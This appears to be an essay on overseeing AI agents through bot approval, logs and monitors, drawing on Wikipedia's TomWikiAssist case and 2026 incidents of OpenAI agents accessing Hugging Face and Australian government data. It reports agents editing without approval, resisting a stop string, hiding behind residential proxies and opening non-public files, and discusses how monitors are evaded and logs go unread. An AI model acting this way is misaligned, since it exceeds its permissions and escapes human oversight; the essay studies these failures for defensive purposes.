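Some bots act on orders from other editors. The operator must then ensure that the bot reliably verifies who gave the order and publicly discloses that person's username, typically in the edit summary. A reader can trace the edit to the bot, its operator and the person who ordered it. However, the policy prefers that the program make the edit through that person's own account, with their authorization. This suits a tool that carries out an exact order, but if an agent used the account, its own choices would also appear under that person's name.

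### What the bot flag hides

Volunteers look for vandalism and mistakes in recent changes, a list of edits across the whole site. By default, the list leaves out edits by accounts with the bot flag. Otherwise, a single bot working at the conventional limit would add 1,200 lines an hour, and a volunteer could easily overlook a deleted section among them.

This saves volunteers a lot of work, but it makes them less likely to notice a bot's mistakes, so reviewers have to catch more problems before they approve a bot. The flag only changes what people see first. The edits remain in the page histories and in the account's public list of contributions. By contrast, a cloud customer who hasn't turned on data events has no entries to look up later.

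The two aims conflict during a trial, when people most need to see the bot's edits. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/Archive 5*, one editor suggested giving bots on an extended trial a temporary flag if their edits would otherwise clog recent changes. The same editor wanted every bot to go through a trial, because even bots that only add links between language editions can go wrong.

A trial is also weaker evidence about an agent than about a conventional bot. Suppose an agent has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake in each edit. It then has about a 60% chance of completing a 50-edit trial without a mistake (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). After approval, 10,000 edits would include about 100 mistakes, all hidden from the default list. A conventional bot can also pass a trial by luck, but it follows fixed rules, so an operator who finds one mistake can correct the rule and search for the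 other pages where it applied, whereas an agent's mistakes may have no such rule in common.

Another weakness of the flag is that it applies to the whole account, although Wikipedia approves bots task by task. If a bot starts doing something outside its approved task, the default list hides those edits too. A shop that wants to spare its owner routine entries should therefore hide only approved types of change, such as refunds under $50 with two matching charges. The agent's first customer merge would then appear at the top of her list.

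### TomWikiAssist

In March 2026, editors found an AI agent working without bot approval under the account name TomWikiAssist. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude, with software called OpenClaw that let it act on its own. It edited pages about AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several articles. The newsletter calls one of them, on Long Bets, a competent summary that could pass a casual review.

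Sources disagree about how long the agent had been editing. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) quotes the agent as claiming "for weeks". But The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) both date its start to the first week of March, and volunteers flagged its writing on March 6, so the agent's claim was probably wrong. Such claims are easy to check on Wikipedia because every account's edits are public and dated.

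Volunteers noticed the account during a routine review of new articles. According to ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre contacted the account, and it immediately admitted to being an AI. The agent also added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and that "I take responsibility" for checking its accuracy and sources. Wikipedia's bot policy instead requires the page to identify an operator, meaning someone who can repair any damage and answer for it later.

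One editor then posted a string of characters meant to trigger safety features in systems built on Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Ellia Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. The block came between March 6 and March 12, the day the agent wrote about it on its blog.

Wikipedia usually lets blocked users write on their own talk page, a discussion page attached to the account. Lebleu used the agent's talk page to ask whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. In the blog post *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), the agent says that the operator had set a general direction, that it had chosen the articles itself, and that nobody had reviewed the edits before they went live. It also calls the block fair because it had never applied for approval.

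An editor posted the string again, but this time the agent didn't stop. It used its talk page to accuse the editor of harassment and incivility, and an administrator then blocked it from that page too. The editor searched the public history of the agent's code on GitHub and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Like a stop button on a bot's user page, the string worked only as long as the agent's software responded to it. The block held because Wikipedia's software enforced it, and the operator couldn't change that software.

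The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI-based financial software. He had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). According to Gizmodo, he said that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the block an overreaction and objected both to the string and to editors' attempts to identify him. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the blog posts are poor evidence of what it would have done on its own.

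Jacobs had some reason to object to the search for his identity, since Wikipedia strictly enforces a rule against revealing editors' real names. But the bot policy requires a link to the operator's Wikipedia account, which can be under a pseudonym. If he had followed it, editors could have questioned him through that account without learning his name. The agent instead gave a full name without being asked, and editors could not tell whether it was correct.

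Some editors argued that existing rules against bot-like editing already covered agents. Others replied that those rules address high speed and volume, while an agent can work at a person's pace. Both points seem right. The policy's definition of a bot depends on whether a person still makes the decisions. Jacobs didn't review TomWikiAssist's edits, so the definition fits it at any speed. But editors can't apply the definition to an agent they haven't recognized, and they can no longer recognize one by the pace of its edits.

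### The 2026 rule on language models

Before TomWikiAssist arrived, Wikipedia already had a guideline, adopted on November 24, 2025, against using large language models to create new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). The agent broke this guideline when it created new articles, but not when it edited existing ones.

The English Wikipedia closed this gap on March 20, 2026, after the block, with a guideline that prohibits editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), published in Wikipedia's own newspaper, describes two exceptions. Editors may use a model to copyedit their own text and to help translate an article from another language edition into English. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026)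 reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Lebleu, who had proposed the change, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

The guideline applies to text whether a person or a program submits it. An agent that only renamed categories wouldn't break it but would still need approval as a bot. In June 2026 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP that Wikipedia doesn't trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly, according to *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026). His statement isn't a rule, because volunteers decide editorial policy.

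Other language editions make their own rules. French Wikipedia banned generative AI for writing articles in September 2026, with 92% of 113 participants in favor, according to KultureGeek's *Wikipédia en français interdit désormais l'IA générative pour rédiger des articles*. The ban also covers discussions between editors, which would include complaints like TomWikiAssist's.

It is hard to tell how well the English rule works. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* reports figures that Lebleu obtained with Pangram's AI detector, which flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts as AI-generated in late 2025 and 15% or 16% in early 2026. Lebleu regards these as minimum figures. She thinks the decline could be due to the new rules, or to models improving faster than detectors. If "early 2026" mostly means the weeks before March 20, the decline is also weak evidence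 of the March guideline's effect.

### Agents that don't identify themselves

TomWikiAssist admitted that it was an agent. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It edited a range of articles through residential proxies, which make traffic look as if it comes from private homes, and ignored warnings until an administrator blocked it.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia's servers, reported a larger case in October 2026. It found edits that it believes came from OpenAI's agents, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). Nearly all were tests in sandboxes, pages set aside for practice, and none appeared on pages that ordinary readers see. A few targeted the settings of a citation tool, apparently to turn it into a relay for fetching data from other websites.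 Nobody had asked for bot approval. The bot policy allows a very small number of test edits in sandboxes without approval, but has no such exception for a tool's settings.

The agents also made millions of automated requests for data and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service of Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. This may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May. Page histories don't record reads, so editors could not have noticed this traffic there. The foundation had to investigate it separately, and expressed concern about how much effort it took to trace the source. It wants AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify.

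### What a company's records lack

Wikipedia limited the damage from TomWikiAssist because of four conditions, and a company's private records meet only some of them:

| Condition | On Wikipedia | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap reversal | Anyone can restore an earlier text | Possible for customer data if the old values survive, but not for refunds or emails |
| Public history | Anyone can read nearly every saved version | Only the owner and her suppliers can see the logs |
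| Many readers | Strangers check articles on subjects they know | The owner, and perhaps an accountant |
| Power to withdraw permission | Any administrator can block a bot | The owner can cancel the agent's login, but her customers can't |

The owner is better placed than Wikipedia to withdraw permission, since she can cut off the agent's access to every system at once. But she may hesitate because she benefits from its work, whereas a Wikipedia administrator usually loses nothing by blocking a bot.

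On Wikipedia, deciding what to reverse takes much longer than reversing it. According to Lebleu, AI-written articles now rarely cite invented sources, but citations that don't support the text are extremely common. An editor may need an hour with the sources before removing the article with a single click. The shop has the same problem with a merge, because somebody has to find out that customer 118 is a different person from customer 104 before restoring her record, which takes seconds.

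The shop can't publish its history to get the readers it lacks, because that would expose its customers' data. But it could borrow Wikipedia's watchlist, which notifies editors of changes to pages they have chosen to follow. If each customer could follow her own record, customer 118 would hear about the merge the day it happened, and she knows better than the owner or the agent whether she and customer 104 are the same person. The shop could give her two weeks to object before it deletes anything.

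## How often recorded trails are read

A watchlist works because somebody cares about each page, but most logs have no such reader. The clearest evidence comes from security breaches, where investigators can compare what the victim's logs contained with how the victim discovered the breach.

In Verizon's *2010 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers cases worked by Verizon and the US Secret Service, 86% of victims had evidence of the breach in their log files, but outsiders discovered 61% of the breaches. The 86% figure probably makes the victims look more careless than they were, because an investigator who knows about a breach can recognize entries that would have looked ordinary before it was discovered.

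Victims now detect a larger share of breaches themselves than they did in 2011. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report by Google's incident investigators, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. According to Fixed Intel, a website that summarizes security news, victims detected 52% of the breaches investigated themselves and learned of 34% from an outsider. The rest probably learned of the breach from the attackers, for instance through a ransom note. In Mandiant's 2011 cases, outsiders informed 94% of victims.

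The median time that intruders go unnoticed also fell, from 146 days in 2015 to 11 in 2024, before rising to 14 in 2025. In 2025 it was 25 days when an outsider reported the intrusion and nine when the victim detected it. All these figures cover only breaches that someone noticed, at organizations that called in investigators.

Account holders have more reason to read their records, since the money is theirs and the law can make them bear a loss they should have spotted. Many still seem not to act on what the records contain. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2023) used data from a large card network to study ten subscription services. Each renewal charge appears on the customer's statement, but cancellations rose when the card was replaced and the customer had to enter a new number to continue. The paper estimates that inattention raised the sellers' revenue by 14% to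 more than 200%. Some customers may have seen the charge and put off canceling, so the estimate isn't a direct measure of reading.

### Rules that require review

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their suppliers to have procedures for regularly reviewing records of system activity, such as audit logs and access reports. Keeping logs without reviewing them breaks the rule, but it doesn't define "regularly".

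Memorial Healthcare System, a hospital operator in Florida, paid $5.5 million in 2017 to settle a case with the US health department. Somebody had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patient records every day from April 2011 to April 2012, affecting 80,000 people. The department found that Memorial hadn't regularly reviewed its activity records, although it had identified the risk in its own analyses since 2007. Someone skimming the log would have seen a valid username and ordinary activity, but a program that compared the log with a list of current staff would have found the problem on the first day.

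The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives drug manufacturers more specific advice in its 2018 guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*, which interprets the current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) regulations. Where those regulations state when staff must check production data, such as after each significant manufacturing step or before the firm releases a batch, the FDA expects staff to review the audit trail at the same time. Otherwise, the firm chooses the interval according to the risk. The person who reviews a record should also review the trail of changes to it, much as a reviewer of a paper form would look at the crossed-out entries.

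The FDA guidance isn't binding, but its method suits a small organization better than HIPAA's does. A manufacturer can't ship a batch until someone has completed the review, so people can't keep postponing it. A hospital can keep operating even if nobody opens its access log for a month. The shop could copy the FDA's approach by having its bookkeeper check the agent's refunds before she closes the day's accounts. She may, however, start clicking through the list without reading it so that she can finish sooner.

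### Approving by rote

Claude Code long asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The human in the loop illusion*, published in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reported that users approved 93% of the prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

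Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. It is more telling that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A plan is a single text that covers the whole task and arrives while the user is deciding what she wants, whereas a permission prompt is one of dozens and interrupts something else.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier model that checks each command before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless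 of when they appeared in the session.

Based on the published counts, adding a human reviewer after the classifier would also have helped little. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with the classifier, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. People might look harder when their own money or code is at risk. But the company's data on real users fit the experiment's results. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance. About 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

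These figures concern approval before an action. Opening a log afterward takes more initiative, because the work is already done and no prompt requires an answer. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's engineer describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in only when he needs to, though he still reviews Claude's work step by step when it touches other teams. One engineer in a vendor's publicity is thin evidence, but his rule is sensible because it focuses his attention on work where a mistake would affect other people.

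### Two incidents in 2026

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI had records of what its agents had done but didn't connect them with the damage until later. The incidents involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | July 11 to 13 | June 18 |
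| Who raised the alarm | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on July 16 | OpenAI |
| When OpenAI identified its agents | July 20 | August 11 or 12 |
| Days from the start of the incident to that date | 9 | 54 or 55 |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). For Medicare, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned in August that an agent had opened non-public files on June 18. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to August 11, while documents tabled in the Australian parliament show only that OpenAI had noted the incident internally by August 12.

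OpenAI read the record of the June incident because of a July attack on a different victim, Hugging Face. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company came across the incident during a wider review of its agents' activity, which it began after that attack. It then waited about another month, until September 10, to tell the Australian government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but now thinks it better to inform people even with partial information.

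Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses the tabled documents to trace what happened to OpenAI's notice. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public. A security team at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, read it almost 36 hours later during a daily sweep. The team confirmed the problem on September 15. On September 18 it was still going through the agency's own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on September 19.

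So there were at least two sets of records, one at each end, and neither had led anyone to the incident in June. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also look at why its systems had failed to detect the breach.

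Reading old records takes much longer than writing them. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data, or 50 million gigabytes. If this were all English text at six characters a word, one person reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 66 million years to read it. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* gives the same figure. OpenAI is using AI models to search the data instead, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

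The review later found that agents had also opened non-public data on past bushfires on a New South Wales government website. Kwon said new safeguards, including live monitoring of tests, had allowed OpenAI to notify that government within 48 hours, according to TVN24's Polish news report *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*. The 48 hours are counted from the discovery, but the access took place in June, as TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* reports, so live monitoring introduced afterward can't have caught it. OpenAI was reporting its findings faster, but the record had still gone unread for about three months.

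### What one person can read

An ordinary company has far less to read, but also fewer people to read it. If its agents complete 200 tasks a day and each task leaves 30 log entries, reading all 6,000 entries at ten seconds each would take about 17 hours. That would occupy two people full time, and ten seconds is hardly enough to look up whether a shop charged an order twice.

A random sample of 5% takes 50 minutes. If the day's log contains *k* bad entries, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is about 1 − 0.95^*k*:

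| Bad entries among the 6,000 | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a mistake an agent keeps making, but a poor way to find a rare one. If an agent makes one wrong merge a day, daily samples have about a 50% chance of including one within two weeks and a 90% chance within 45 days, by which time the shop has 45 wrong merges to undo. A single large refund to the wrong person will probably never appear in a sample.

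The formula assumes that bad entries are scattered at random. A reader usually needs to see a whole task to judge it, as with the chat message that might have contained a secret key, so it makes sense to read ten tasks a day instead of 300 separate entries, which takes the same 50 minutes. But if all twenty bad entries belong to one task, the chance of seeing any of them falls from 64% to 5%.

The reader also has to recognize a bad entry when she sees it. If she caught only 13.6% of the bad entries in her sample, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, her chance of finding at least one of twenty scattered bad entries would be about 13%. An auditor who has set time aside should do better than a programmer who wants to get on with her work, but the auditor may still miss some.

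The sample size can vary by kind of entry. If 40 of the 6,000 entries are refunds, reading all 40 takes less than seven minutes.

### Ways to read less

A program can remove the entries that have an obvious explanation and leave the rest for a person to read. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) tried this on logs of employees opening patient records at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Their software searched the hospital's database for a reason for each access, such as an appointment between that doctor and that patient, and found one for more than 94% of them. If a program did as well on the company's 6,000 entries, about 360 would remain, which a person could read in an hour.

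An explained entry can still be wrong. If a doctor treated a patient last month and opened her file today out of curiosity, the earlier treatment would explain the access. Similarly, an exception list that accepted a shared phone number as a reason to merge customers would leave out every merge the shop's agent made for that reason all year, including any mistaken ones.

A baseline, like the one that exposed the Storm-0558 intruders, works similarly, except that the company describes what is normal instead of looking for a reason. Baselines are harder to set for agents because their steps vary from run to run. The shop would do better to watch results, such as the number of refunds per day or the first email to an unfamiliar address. It should also set the limits itself, because a baseline calculated from past activity would treat a mistake the agent has always made as normal.

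Another remedy is to let the affected party read the trail, since it knows what it didn't ask for. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. In the Medicare case, however, the agency noticed nothing and depended on the company whose agent had caused the problem. A sensible arrangement would have both sides read the trail and give each a quick way to reach the other, because a notice sent to a public inbox is seen only when somebody next checks it.

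Notices also give their recipients more to read. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations about its agents' activity. TechCentral.ie notes that such a notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent compromised a system, so each recipient has to check its own logs to find out. If most notices turn out to be harmless, recipients may start treating them the way Claude Code's users treat permission prompts.

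Automated review can cover every record, which no person can do. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records of its models' interactions for similar intrusions into Australian government services. A company representative told the inquiry that Anthropic had found none. The quality of such a search depends on the program that runs it, which makes two kinds of mistakes.

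A reviewing program misses things, as Anthropic's classifier did in the experiment. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with synthetic examples built to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On examples Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A company that updates its reviewing program should therefore retest it on old cases as well as new ones.

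The program also raises false alarms, which matter more when bad entries are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 89% of bad entries and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. On a day with 20 bad entries among the 6,000, it would flag about 18 of them along with 60 good ones, so roughly one alarm in four would be real. On a day with a single bad entry, it would raise about 61 alarms, at most one of them real. After a few weeks of such days, whoever checks the alarms may stop checking them carefully.

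The number of alarms alone is therefore weak evidence of quality. Anthropic reports that the classifier refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, and calls this evidence that the classifier was "doing real work". The evidence would be stronger if someone had counted how many of the refused actions were dangerous.

### What an unread record is still good for

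Records that are rarely read are still useful, because several of their uses don't depend on regular review. Recovery needs no human reader, since a database processes its own write-ahead log after a crash. The old values from a merge are useful when a customer complains, even if nobody has looked at them since the merge.

Records kept for investigation need to be read only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's record of June 18 went unread for almost eight weeks, but the company could still use it to find out what its agent had done. It is now searching records back to November 2025, and most of the organizations it has informed would probably never have found out otherwise. Verizon's 86% can be interpreted the same way, since investigators could use the logs that the victims had neglected.

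A record has to survive until someone reads it. When Services Australia was checking its logs on September 18, the agent's June 18 visit was 92 days old. Under a 90-day retention period, like that of AWS's free event history, its entries would have expired two days earlier. A company that rarely reads its logs should therefore keep them longer than one that reads them every day.

Deterrence is the weakest of the three arguments. People might behave better if they know that a system records what they do, even if they suspect that nobody looks. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) provides some evidence against this. In a trial at a large US academic medical center, the hospital emailed a warning to 219 of the 444 employees whom a monitoring system had identified as opening patient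 records without authorization. Four of the 219 (2%) did it again in the following weeks, compared with 90 of the 225 who got no email (40%).

The hospital recorded both groups in the same way, so the log alone did not stop the 90. One email showing that somebody had read the log stopped nearly everyone in the other group. This suggests that a company deters more misuse by reading a small part of its log and responding quickly than by keeping a perfect log and not responding to it.

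An agent that starts each job with no memory of the last one can't learn from such an email. The warning has to go to someone who can change the agent, such as the owner who writes its instructions or the supplier who trains it. The prospect of customers checking the log could deter a supplier that has promised to pay for wrong refunds, but the supplier would have little reason to worry about a log it knows none of its customers open.
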